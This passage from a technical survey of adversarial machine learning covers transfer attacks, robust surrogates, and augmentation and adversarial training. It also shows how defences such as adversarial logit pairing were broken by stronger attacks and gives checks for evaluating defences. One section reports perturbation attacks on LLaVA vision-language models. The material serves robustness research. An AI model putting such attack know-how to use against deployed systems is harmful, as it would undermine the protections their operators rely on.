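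Suppose two maps each mark 100 locations as sensitive, and 40 of those locations appear in both. If the signs agree at 30 of the shared locations and differ at 10, the similarity is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2. A high similarity therefore requires both models to be sensitive at the same locations and with the same signs.

The similarity was close to zero between two ordinary classifiers and between an ordinary and a robust one. It was consistently positive between robust classifiers, and these pairs also had higher normalised transfer rates. The robust models' maps concentrated on the objects in the image, while those of ordinary models looked like scattered noise. In a similar example from Awad and colleagues, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs of an ostrich in a photograph, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background.

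The maps are an imperfect measure of alignment because they use the same cutoff, 0.00001, for every model. If a model has larger gradients, more locations count as sensitive even if the pattern is unchanged. Adversarial training shrinks gradients, so gradient size alone could explain part of the contrast between the two groups. Like other gradient comparisons, the maps also describe only the unaltered image.

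Wang and colleagues also argue that shared sensitivity matters more than attack design, because at 4/255 PGD transfers between robust classifiers about as well as OPS, an attack designed for transfer (5.8% and 5.9% on average). But attack design still matters between robust models. OPS matches PGD's transfer rate at 4/255 despite a much lower average white-box success rate (10.9% compared with 30.2%), so a larger part of its effect carries over. At 16/255, OPS transfers clearly better, at 48.5% compared with PGD's 37.2%.

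The same grouping appears in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Wang and colleagues attacked four versions of one such model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, that differ only in the visual encoder, the network that converts the image into input for the language model. One version uses the ordinary CLIP encoder, and the other three use FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP, which are adversarially trained encoders with the same architecture.

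At 4/255, examples made with CLIP caused wrong answers on the three robust versions at most 0.6% of the time. Examples made with one robust encoder succeeded on the others 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, compared with 12.8% to 13.8% for white-box attacks on those versions. Transfer between robust encoders therefore succeeded at 43% to 91% of the white-box rate. The highest rates were between FARE and SimCLIP, both made by unsupervised adversarial fine-tuning. A shared architecture can't explain the pattern, because CLIP has the same architecture.

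These normalised rates are probably too high. At 16/255, examples made with TeCoA succeeded on the SimCLIP version 34.8% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the white-box attack on that version. The difference is eight questions in 500, but it suggests that the white-box attack misses some perturbations that would work. Purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier, share weaknesses to a greater extent. Examples made through a single purifier had an average success rate of 80.4% at 4/255.

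*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) tested the hypothesis that adversarially trained models are highly similar. As robustness increased, the models' mechanisms for representing images became more similar, but their predictions on ordinary images agreed less often, probably because their final classification layers had not fully converged.

Robust surrogates may improve targeted transfer less than these results suggest, because all the tests above were untargeted. A perturbation might disturb the same internal features in two robust models but make them predict different wrong classes, which would count as a success in an untargeted test and a failure in a targeted one. However, the targeted experiments of Springer and colleagues did find a substantial gain.

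### Whether the surrogate's degree of robustness matters

Djilani and colleagues advise attackers to choose a surrogate whose level of robustness matches the target model's. For each transfer attack, however, they compared only one robust surrogate with one ordinary surrogate, so they showed that a robust surrogate helps against robust models but not that the levels have to match. GHOST's normalised rate was in fact similar on target models of very different robustness, at 28% on ResNet-18 and 31% on Swin-L.

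To test whether a surrogate's level of robustness affects transfer, Fenaux and colleagues divided 68 defended CIFAR-10 models into ten groups by robustness and drew one surrogate at random from each. They used each surrogate to attack all the other defended models with the nine attacks. For each attack, they calculated the correlation between the surrogate's accuracy under white-box AutoAttack and how effective its examples were against the other models. The correlations were between −0.5 and 0.5, so the researchers concluded that the surrogate's robustness is not a significant factor.

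Ten surrogates are too few for such a firm conclusion. With ten surrogates, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.9. The surrogates also differed in architecture and training method, which could hide a moderate effect.

Averaging over all the defended target models can also hide the benefit of matching a surrogate's robustness to the target's. Suppose a weakly robust surrogate succeeds on 20% of images against weakly robust targets and 10% against strongly robust ones, and a strongly robust surrogate does the reverse. Matching then doubles the success rate, but both surrogates average 15%, so the correlation between surrogate robustness and average success is zero and the experiment could not have detected the effect.

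The results of Wang and colleagues nevertheless suggest the same for at least one target model. White-box PGD at 4/255 succeeds on 14.2% of images against the robust ConvNeXt-B and 42.0% against the robust ViT-B. Yet attacks crafted on these two models transfer to the robust ResNet-50 at similar rates, 6.8% and 7.4%. The surrogate's architecture seems to matter more when ViT-B is the target. Attacks crafted on Swin-B, the other transformer, succeed on 13.6% of images, compared with 7.4% and 8.4% for those crafted on the two convolutional networks.

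Springer and colleagues tested surrogates with a much wider range of training budgets than the defended models on RobustBench, most of which have had strong adversarial training. Targeted success on robust models rose with the surrogate's robustness, which is evidence that the degree of robustness matters.

The two findings are therefore compatible. Switching from an undefended surrogate to a robust one matters a great deal, and so does the difference between light and strong training. Among strongly trained models, further differences in robustness seem to matter less than architecture and the choice of attack. To test whether exact matching helps, a researcher would have to vary the training budgets of the surrogate and target together while keeping both architectures fixed, which none of the four studies did.

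## Models trained with data augmentation

Three of the seven robustly trained models in the TTP and M3D experiments had no adversarial training. TTP with a single surrogate had a targeted success rate of 30.17% against one of them, SIN, compared with 45.40% against the model adversarially trained at ℓ2 0.1. Judged by transfer alone, training on repainted photographs seems to protect a model better than light adversarial training does, but white-box attacks reverse that order.

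### AugMix

AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues designed for unforeseen corruptions and not for deliberate attacks, treats each training image as follows:

1. Build three chains, each of which applies one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating or shearing the image.
2. Average the three results, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. Blend this average with the original image in a random proportion.
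4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 to make a second variant.
5. Train the network to label the original correctly, with a penalty if its predictions for the original and the two variants differ.

The loss is

$$L(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\cdot\tfrac13\Big(D_{KL}(p_{\text{orig}}\|M)+D_{KL}(p_1\|M)+D_{KL}(p_2\|M)\Big),$$

where p_orig, p₁ and p₂ are the predicted probabilities for the three images, M is their average and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If a two-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on both variants, the term multiplied by λ is about 0.05. It is zero when all three predictions agree.

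In AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues left out every operation that overlapped with their test corruptions, including noise and blur. The method still cut a ResNet-50's error on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 80.6 to 68.4, on a scale where AlexNet, a much older network, scores 100.

### Stylized ImageNet

Stylized ImageNet targets a different weakness, the tendency of networks to rely on texture more than shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When an ordinary ResNet-50 chose one of the two classes, it chose the one matching the shape 22% of the time, compared with 96% for people.

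They repainted every ImageNet photograph once, in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The repainting keeps the outlines and the label but replaces the local texture, so that texture no longer indicates the class. A ResNet-50 trained only on these images is called the SIN model, and one trained on both these images and the original photographs is called SIN-IN.

SIN classified by shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate than the ordinary network under almost all the distortions tested, such as added noise and reduced contrast, although it had trained on none of them. However, its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.18%, compared with 76.13% for the ordinary network and 74.59% for SIN-IN.

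### Average and worst-case alterations

Neither method searches for the worst alteration, which is far more harmful than the average one in an image with many pixel values. If every entry of a model's gradient has the same magnitude, then to first order the worst perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget changes the loss √d times as much as a typical perturbation with random signs, where d is the number of pixel values (√d is about 388 for these models). A model can therefore be very stable under random noise and still be easy to attack.

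Training against worst-case perturbations also does little to protect models against corruption. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four architectures on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and found that adversarial training lowered their average error only from 29.0% to 27.2%, while AugMix lowered it to 12.5%.

### White-box results

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, ran the same untargeted white-box attack on 48 versions of ResNet-50. They used 40-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.5/255, because models trained without adversarial training lose almost all their accuracy at larger budgets. The last column shows the drop in accuracy as a share of the accuracy without an attack.

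| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at 0.5/255 | Correctly classified images broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.15% | 18.39% | 76% |
| AugMix | 77.53% | 30.96% | 60% |
| SIN-IN | 74.59% | 22.47% | 70% |
| SIN | 60.18% | 12.33% | 80% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, 0.1 | 74.79% | 53.76% | 28% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, 0.5 | 73.17% | 64.30% | 12% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 0.5 | 73.74% | 65.11% | 12% |
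| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 1 | 72.04% | 66.39% | 8% |

SIN is the weakest model in the table. The attack made it misclassify 80% of the images it had classified correctly, using a budget 32 times smaller than the 16/255 of the transfer experiments. Naseer and colleagues used the publicly released stylized models, and the accuracies of SIN and SIN-IN in the table match those that Geirhos and colleagues published, so the table almost certainly covers the same networks that Naseer and colleagues tested.

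The true vulnerability rates are probably even higher. Gavrikov and Keuper moved each pixel value by 2/255 per step, four times the whole budget, so nearly every step pushed the value to one edge of the permitted range or the other, and the attack could not make finer adjustments. SIN is not robust either way, but this limitation weakens the evidence that it is less robust than the ordinary network, since the two differ by only four percentage points.

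An earlier test with a different setup produced the same order. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) attacked three ResNet-50 models with three steps of PGD at a budget of 3/32. The norm is almost certainly ℓ2, because an ordinary network could not keep half its accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 24/255. Accuracy was 39.6% for SIN, 52.1% for the ordinary model and 53.9% for the model trained on both kinds of image. At twice the budget, it was 25.5%, 34.7% and 38.5%.

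These attacks succeed if the model predicts any wrong class, whereas TTP and M3D aim for a particular one. M3D already succeeds in 65.36% of targeted attempts on SIN at 16/255, and a targeted white-box attack would probably do much better. In Naseer and colleagues' experiments, targeted PGD at 16/255 succeeded for 93.74% of images on its own surrogate, an ordinary ResNet-50, and SIN appears no harder to attack directly than that network. SIN's low targeted rates under GAP and TTP are therefore almost entirely due to weak transfer.

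AugMix, by contrast, gives some protection at 0.5/255, as do other augmentation methods. NoisyMix, which adds noise to mixed images, kept 50.70% accuracy in the same test, close to the model adversarially trained at ℓ2 0.1. This protection seems to disappear at larger perturbation budgets. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, AutoAttack reduces nearly all models without adversarial training to less than 10% accuracy.

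### Why SIN resists transfer

AugMix and SIN-IN both train on ordinary photographs, so they can keep using the textures that an ordinary surrogate uses, whereas SIN trains on no ordinary photographs. If an ordinary surrogate relies mainly on texture, TTP's perturbations should mostly add the target class's texture, which SIN has learned to ignore. Gavrikov and Keuper measured shape bias, the share of shape choices in the cue-conflict test, at 0.21 for the ordinary network, 0.30 for AugMix and 0.81 for SIN, which is consistent with this explanation.

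M3D succeeds against SIN even though its surrogates all started as ordinary networks. This rules out the strongest form of this hypothesis, that attacks on an ordinary surrogate leave SIN's features untouched. Such attacks may still disturb SIN's features less than they disturb the features of AugMix or SIN-IN. The choice of target classes doesn't explain the difference. When Naseer and colleagues repeated the single-surrogate attack with 100 target classes instead of ten, the success rate on SIN was 31.0%, almost the same as before.

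*Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* (2019) tested attacks that alter the edges in an image. A model that relies on shape should be more vulnerable to these than a model that relies on texture. Compared with an ordinary ResNet-50, one trained on both ordinary and stylized images (SIN-IN) was 6 percentage points less accurate under one edge attack and 6 points more accurate under another. A model trained only on stylized images (SIN) might have given a clearer answer, since the SIN-IN model can still use texture.

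Shape bias also does not predict how well a model resists attacks in general. The model adversarially trained at ℓ∞ 1 has a shape bias of only 0.45, but it resisted TTP's ensemble far better than SIN did. Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant correlation between shape bias and accuracy under PGD among models without adversarial training. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reviews the wider claim that shape bias makes models robust and also finds no clear causal link.

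One reason may be that SIN's shape cues depend on fine detail. Gavrikov and Keuper blurred test images by removing their high frequencies and measured how much of its normal accuracy each model kept. SIN kept 56%, compared with 63% for the ordinary network and 74% for the model adversarially trained at ℓ∞ 1. Geirhos and colleagues had also found that blurring was the only distortion that hurt SIN more than the ordinary network. If SIN recognises shapes by their sharp edges, a small perturbation computed from SIN's own gradients could alter those edges, while one made for a texture-based surrogate would often leave them intact.

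A more direct test would be to attack SIN from a surrogate that was also trained only on stylized images but has a different architecture. If differences in features block transfer, the success rate should rise towards the rate on SIN-IN. Measuring gradient alignment between SIN and ordinary networks would also help.

### Mixup and CutMix

Mixup and CutMix combine two training images and their labels. Mixup averages the images pixel by pixel, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into the other and weights the labels by the area each image covers. Developers introduced both methods to improve ordinary accuracy, but the methods soon gained a reputation for improving adversarial robustness as well.

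Mixup's reputation for robustness came largely from tests against FGSM, a single-step attack. In *Manifold Mixup* (2018), a CIFAR-10 network kept 36.32% accuracy under FGSM with ordinary training, 71.51% with Mixup and 77.50% with a version that mixes the network's internal features. The published figure for adversarial training was 56.10%, so mixing appeared to work better. The paper also reports that its method did not significantly improve robustness to PGD.

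Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *AugRmixAT*, tested several training methods on CIFAR-10 with one architecture and a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255:

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.06% | 56.30% | 0.76% |
| Mixup | 97.12% | 65.71% | 2.99% |
| CutMix | 96.90% | 41.40% | 1.63% |
| AugMix | 96.49% | 53.38% | 0.23% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 87.06% | 59.04% | 51.11% |

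Under FGSM, a model trained with Mixup is more accurate than an adversarially trained one, but 20 steps of PGD reduce its accuracy to 2.99%. In *Teach me how to Interpolate a Myriad of Embeddings* (2022), Mixup and CutMix likewise had error rates between 98% and 100% on CIFAR images under PGD.

FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, so it can miss successful perturbations that PGD finds when the loss surface curves sharply nearby.

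The mixed labels seem to be what weakens FGSM. *The Power of Many* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without soft labels, which spread some of the probability over several classes. Soft labels raised accuracy under attack from 3.91% to 21.14% for Mixup and from 3.75% to 44.15% for AugMix. Without them, both methods did slightly worse than ordinary training, which kept 4.60%. The figures for ordinary training and for AugMix without soft labels match the study's FGSM results, so the comparison probably used FGSM throughout and doesn't show that soft labels protect against stronger attacks.

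The study also ran PGD on models trained with each of ten augmentation methods, and none kept more than 13.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Even these figures may be too high, because on CIFAR-100 the ordinary network did better under PGD (5.98%) than under FGSM (2.81%), which suggests that the PGD attack was weak.

Results on transferred examples can be as misleading as results on FGSM. Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-100 models on PGD examples made on an ordinary network. AugMix kept higher accuracy than the adversarially trained model on these examples (68.42% against 60.79%), but much lower accuracy under 20 steps of white-box PGD (0.38% against 26.48%). The pattern is milder in *Observations on K-image Expansion of Image-Mixing Augmentation for Classification* (2021), where a CutMix variant did better than CutMix on transferred examples but not under a white-box attack.

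Some researchers still report only the weaker tests. *Region Mixup* (2024) evaluates a new variant with FGSM and with Square Attack limited to 100 queries. It omits PGD for the stated reason that the attack's strength "diminishes the practical relevance of any observed performance enhancements".

### Augmentation within adversarial training

Augmentation can raise robust accuracy when combined with adversarial training. In AugRmixAT, Liu and colleagues start from three versions of each batch: the original images, AugMix variants, and adversarial examples computed against the current model. They mix images within each version, using Mixup, CutMix or a similar method, and penalise the model when its predictions differ between versions. The configuration that puts the most weight on the adversarial examples kept 57.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.11% for standard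 adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 30.18% and 26.48%.

Augmentation may not account for the whole gain, because the loss changed too. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between predictions on clean and adversarial images, reached 51.79% on CIFAR-10 without the extra augmentation. Augmentation and the remaining differences therefore account for up to 5.7 percentage points. AutoAttack might have lowered all of these figures.

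More emphasis on augmentation doesn't necessarily improve robustness to attacks. When Liu and colleagues raised the weight of the AugMix penalty from 1 to 5 in a smaller network, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 89.28% to 91.05%, but accuracy under PGD fell from 49.23% to 39.00%. Raising the weight of the adversarial penalty from 1 to 32 lowered accuracy on corrupted images to 76.41% and raised accuracy under PGD to 54.86%.

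By 2026, the leading method was to add images from a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that during adversarial training, robustness on new images often starts to decline while the training loss is still falling. Large amounts of varied data, they report, counter this better than other known remedies. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, they used between 1 million and 50 million generated images and still trained adversarially, with ten steps of PGD.

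Huang and colleagues also trained the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features, which improved accuracy with and without an attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Those features alone give little protection. A simple classifier built on them without adversarial training withstood very small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but it was much less robust than an adversarially trained one.

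RobustBench's rankings show the same division between the two uses of augmentation. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that all the top models for adversarial robustness used generated images, while the top models for corruption robustness used only rule-based augmentation. The top models for adversarial robustness also all use adversarial training. Because the models differ in size and training, the rankings can't show how much the generated images contributed.

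## Defences that fell to stronger attacks and the checks that followed

Mixup looked robust only because researchers tested it with a weak attack, and the same has happened to methods designed as defences. Two ImageNet defences from 2017 and 2018 did well in their developers' tests, but stronger attacks later defeated them almost completely. The developers of a 2026 speech-recognition defence ran the stronger attacks themselves, and its advantage over standard training shrinks as the attacker learns more about the model.

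### Ensemble adversarial training

Running PGD on every training image takes a lot of compute, so early adversarial training on ImageNet used a single gradient step. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined an Inception v3 network trained this way. It mislabelled 22.0% of images without an attack and only 26.6% under a one-step white-box attack with a budget of 16/256. Yet adversarial examples made on an ordinary Inception v4 raised the error to 36.3%, and a white-box attack that used half its budget on a random step before computing the gradient raised it to 64.8%.

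Training against single-step attacks can lower the loss by making the model robust, or by making its gradient at the original image so misleading that a single step yields only a weak perturbation. The measurements suggest that the gradient became misleading, because a single step reached only 7% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached, compared with 19% on an ordinary Inception v3. Low sensitivity can't explain the low error, since the model's average gradient was larger than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10).

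Tramèr and colleagues therefore took some of the training examples from other networks, whose gradients the model in training could not influence:

1. Take two or three ordinary networks that are already trained, and keep their weights fixed.
2. For each batch of images, pick at random either the current model or one of the fixed networks.
3. Run a single-step attack on the chosen network and replace half of the batch with the results.
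4. Update the current model on the mixed batch, using the correct labels.

The table gives error rates, with the last column showing the most damaging of 20 transfer attacks from networks that played no part in the training:

| Model | No attack | White-box, one step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
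| Inception v3, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

These rates count every wrong label, including errors the models make without an attack. The strongest transfer attack made the defended Inception-ResNet misclassify about 9% of the images it had classified correctly, against 31% for the ordinary version. The defended model also came first among 70 submissions in the opening round of the 2017 Google Brain competition, averaging 95.3% accuracy under the other teams' attacks, compared with 97.9% without an attack.

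Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that ensemble adversarial training did not protect against white-box attacks with several steps or a random start. They gave no separate figures for these attacks, and argued that they mattered to a black-box attacker only if they transferred reliably. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reports that, at a perturbation size of 16/255, its strongest white-box attack reduced accuracy to 1.3% for a network trained with this method and 0.7% for an ordinary network.

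Kannan and colleagues also found a better transfer attack by replacing the ordinary networks used as surrogates with one adversarially trained on multi-step attacks. Accuracy under transfer attack fell from 66.6% to 47.1%. The 66.6% matches the 33.4% error of the Inception v3 with three fixed networks. If that is the model they tested throughout, the original transfer attacks caused errors on about 12% of the images it had classified correctly and the new one on 38%, while a white-box attack did so on about 98%. Weak transfer therefore explains nearly all the failures of the original transfer attacks.

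### The same Inception models in 2026

Researchers still use these networks to test whether new attacks defeat robust models. Each is a single network trained on examples that came from several networks, but Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, call them "secured DNNs" and describe each as an ensemble of three or four networks.

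The attack computes gradients on copies of the image that it distorts as if the camera had moved. With the strongest version, computed on a ResNet-50 at a budget of 16/255, the two defended Inception v3 models misclassified 65.3% and 59.8% of images, and the defended Inception-ResNet misclassified 39.4%. An ordinary Inception v3 misclassified 98.5%. Ensemble adversarial training therefore still hinders transfer, but the defended networks have almost no white-box robustness at this budget, so the 65.3% does not show that the attack can defeat a robust model.

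The same table has a separate adversarially trained model, whose error rate of 43.5% is close to the defended Inception-ResNet's 39.4% but probably has a different cause. Across the five attacks tested from ResNet-50, the adversarially trained model's rate only ranges from 40.9% to 43.5%, which suggests that most of it is clean error. The defended Inception-ResNet's rate rises from 23.2% to 39.4%, so much of it must come from the attacks. Liang, Cao and Xiao average the rates over 12 defences, including these models and purifiers, and report a rise from 42.1% for the best earlier attack to 45.4%. The three Inception models account for nearly half of that gain.

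*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses only Inception models of this generation as its adversarially trained targets. Its attack alters images through a diffusion model and has no pixel budget, so its average success rate of 62.78% isn't comparable with results at 16/255. The defended networks are also a poor test of whether the attack can overcome a defence, because it succeeded against them at least as often as against an ordinary network. It caused errors on 60.6% of images for an ordinary Inception v3 and on 64.4% to 65.6% for three defended versions.

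### Adversarial logit pairing

The main proposal of Kannan and colleagues was a defence of their own. Adversarial logit pairing trains on both original images and adversarial versions of them, and adds a penalty when the model's logits differ between the two:

$$\lambda\,\|f(x)-f(\tilde x)\|_2^2,$$

where f(x) is the list of logits for the original image, x̃ is its adversarial version and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the logits are 10, 6 and 2 for a photograph and 7, 8 and 2 for its altered version, the squared distance is 13. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the model that both images belong to the same class. The penalty adds the information that they are versions of the same photograph.

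An Inception v3 trained in this way kept 27.9% accuracy under targeted white-box attacks with a budget of 16/255, and a ResNet-101 kept 30.2%. Without the penalty, an Inception v3 adversarially trained on the same mixture of images kept only 3.9%. But the attacks ran for at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. Even at the largest step size, a pixel needs eight steps to reach the edge of the budget, which leaves few steps for correcting a wrong direction.

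Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a ResNet that the developers had released with their code. Raising the number of steps in the developers' own attack from 20 to 100 already reduced accuracy significantly. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps:

| Test at 16/255 | Result |
|---|---|
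| Accuracy that the developers reported, targeted attack | 27.9% |
| Accuracy under the longer targeted attack | 0.6% |
| Images assigned to the randomly chosen target class | 98.6% |
| Accuracy under an untargeted attack | 0.1% |

The 98.6% is the most informative figure for targeted transfer because it counts only predictions of the target class. Accuracy under a targeted attack also falls when the model predicts a class that is neither the correct class nor the target.

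Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images. In some cases, the defended network's loss was lower and bumpier close to the image than an ordinary network's, so gradient descent needed more steps to find an adversarial example. But with perturbations of up to 16/255, both networks' accuracy fell to roughly 0%. The researchers also point out that the defence's developers computed the training examples with targeted attacks. These attacks lower the loss on a wrong class, which doesn't necessarily produce the perturbation that most raises the loss on the true class.

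The two sets of figures describe different networks. The 27.9% belongs to an Inception v3, and the developers told Engstrom and colleagues that their published results came from models they had not released. The successful attack shows that the released model was not robust. It also makes the 27.9% doubtful, because the developers' tests used so few steps, but it doesn't directly measure the robustness of the unreleased models.

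### TransferBreaker

Many organisations take a public speech-recognition model and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on their own recordings. An attacker can use the public model as a surrogate for the private one. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on three languages and four models in *TransferBreaker*. Attacks made on the public version raised the average word error rate of ordinarily fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 92.6%. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

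Standard adversarial fine-tuning, which computes perturbations on the model in training, reduced the rate under attack to 42.8%. TransferBreaker reduced it to 27.8%. It differs in three ways:

1. For each training step, it picks at random between a perturbation computed on the public model and a hybrid one computed from the gradients of both models.
2. It trains on the original recording and the altered one, with the correct transcript for both.
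3. It penalises the distance between the new model's internal representation of the altered recording and the public model's representation of the original.

A first-order calculation shows why training on the public model's perturbations is so effective against this attack. To first order, standard adversarial fine-tuning minimises the ordinary loss plus ε times the size of the gradient. With perturbations from the public model alone, the objective is instead

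$$L_t+\varepsilon\,\langle\nabla_x L_t,\,u_b\rangle,$$

where L_t is the loss of the model in training and u_b is the direction of the public model's perturbation. Standard training has to shrink the gradient. The alternative can succeed by turning the gradient away from u_b, even if it stays large. In the terms of the two causes of failed transfer, standard training reduces sensitivity and the alternative reduces alignment.

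Nafez and colleagues recognised that an informed attacker could get round this, so they added the hybrid perturbations. They tested the result with an adaptive attack, in which an attacker who knows the defence trains a surrogate with the same method on different recordings and uses it to make the adversarial examples. Under this attack, TransferBreaker averaged 43.1% and standard adversarial fine-tuning averaged 45.0%.

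The comparison between 27.8% and 43.1% is slightly uneven because the first figure covers 12 combinations of language and model and the second covers only six. On those six, the rates under the simpler attack are 24.0% and 37.6%. TransferBreaker's advantage on these combinations falls from 13.7 percentage points to 1.9.

White-box results are available for four of the six combinations. The table averages the published figures over those four:

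| Word error rate | Public-model perturbations only | TransferBreaker | Standard adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.1% | 17.0% | 18.2% |
| Attack made on the public model | 24.7% | 25.9% | 40.6% |
| White-box attack | 65.6% | 57.8% | 57.6% |

The advantage disappears under a white-box attack, where TransferBreaker is 0.4 to 0.5 points worse on three combinations and 0.6 points better on the fourth. The version trained only on public-model perturbations looks the most robust of the three under the transfer attack but is clearly the least robust under the white-box attack.

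TransferBreaker provides some genuine robustness. Transfer attacks alone push ordinarily fine-tuned versions of the same models to a rate of 91.6%, well above TransferBreaker's rate under white-box attack. But standard adversarial fine-tuning gives about the same robustness, and the rest of TransferBreaker's apparent advantage comes from poorer transfer. On TransferBreaker, the attack built on the public model causes 22% of the increase in errors that a white-box attack causes, compared with 57% on the standard version.

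Nafez and colleagues present this as a success, and it is one for their purpose of stopping attackers who have only the public model. Their model is also no less robust to white-box attacks than one given standard training. Even attacks built on a surrogate trained on the same recordings as the target, with only the random seed changed, caused 8 to 9 points less error than a white-box attack. A company that keeps its weights private may reasonably value that gap, but the 27.8% does not measure how many damaging perturbations exist.

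### Gradient masking

White-box attacks revealed the weakness of the ensemble-trained networks, but such attacks can fail too. Gradient masking is the usual reason when the gradient itself is at fault. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose gradients prevent standard attacks from finding adversarial examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists three ways in which this happens, and each has a remedy:

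- **Shattered gradients.** The defence includes an operation with no useful derivative. If it rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can keep the rounding when running the model and ignore it when computing the gradient.
- **Random gradients.** The defence alters the image or the network at random, so a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Averaging gradients over many runs gives a more reliable direction.
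- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence passes the image through a network repeatedly. If each of 50 passes halves the gradient, less than a quadrillionth of it remains. The attacker can search directly among the outputs of this process instead of computing gradients through it.

Athalye and colleagues used three such techniques to circumvent seven of the nine defences they examined from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Kannan and colleagues, the PGD-based adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was the only defence of this empirical type that Athalye and colleagues could not break.

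Masking can also arise without being designed in. The single-step Inception model had no added rounding or randomness, but its training rewarded a loss surface on which the training attack worked badly.

A transferred example doesn't use the target model's gradients, so gradient masking doesn't by itself make a transfer attack fail. But if a transfer attack fails because the surrogate is a poor match for the target, and a white-box attack fails because of masking, the two failures appear to confirm each other, and the model can be mistaken for a robust one.

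### Four checks on a failed attack

Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist of common flaws in evaluations, but warned that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". Which checks apply depends on the defence, and an evaluation can pass them all and still miss a working attack. Four of the checks are especially relevant to a low transfer rate.

A white-box attack should succeed at least as often as transfer and query attacks, because someone with the full model can also submit transferred examples or ignore the gradients. If a transfer attack does better, the white-box search has missed perturbations that are known to exist. The single-step Inception model fails this check, since it made more errors on transferred examples than under a one-step white-box attack. The check would not have revealed the weakness of adversarial logit pairing, because accuracy in the developers' own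 tests followed the expected order, at 27.9% under white-box attacks and 46.7% under transfer attacks.

An attack with an unlimited perturbation budget should always succeed. If a targeted attack still fails, its search is faulty, because the budget allows it to turn the image into a real photograph of the target class. An untargeted attack needs only half the pixel range, which is enough to turn every photograph the same grey. The model must then give the same answer for every image, and with 1,000 equally common classes that answer is right for 0.1% of them. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the attack works at small budgets, where successful perturbations may be much harder to find.

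Running a converged attack for more steps should make little difference to its success rate. If the rate is still rising, the reported figure depends on when the researcher stopped. Adversarial logit pairing failed this check when the attack was extended from 20 steps to 100. A flat curve is weaker evidence, because an attack with a zero gradient doesn't improve with more steps either. Using several random starting points and a different loss can help distinguish a converged search from a stuck one.

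Finally, the attack should fit the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) began each evaluation by reading the defence's paper for reasons it might still be vulnerable. They then built a loss on which gradient descent could succeed, chose a method for minimising it, and repeated both steps as they learned from failed attempts. A standard attack may fail because of a detail of the defence unrelated to how many successful perturbations exist. They add that a defence they break may still contain a useful idea, but that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive evaluation.

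### Applying the checks to a low transfer rate

A successful example counts however the attacker found it, whereas a failure is only as informative as the search behind it. It therefore makes sense to look for successes first:

1. **Recount the published rate.** Keep only images that the target model classifies correctly, and count only the outcome the attacker wanted. If the rate changes substantially, the original figure partly measured clean error.
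2. **Try the same examples on undefended models.** If they rarely succeed there either, as with targeted attacks at 4/255, the low rate is no evidence for the defence. If they succeed often, the defence is responsible for the difference, but it may have reduced either vulnerability or transfer.
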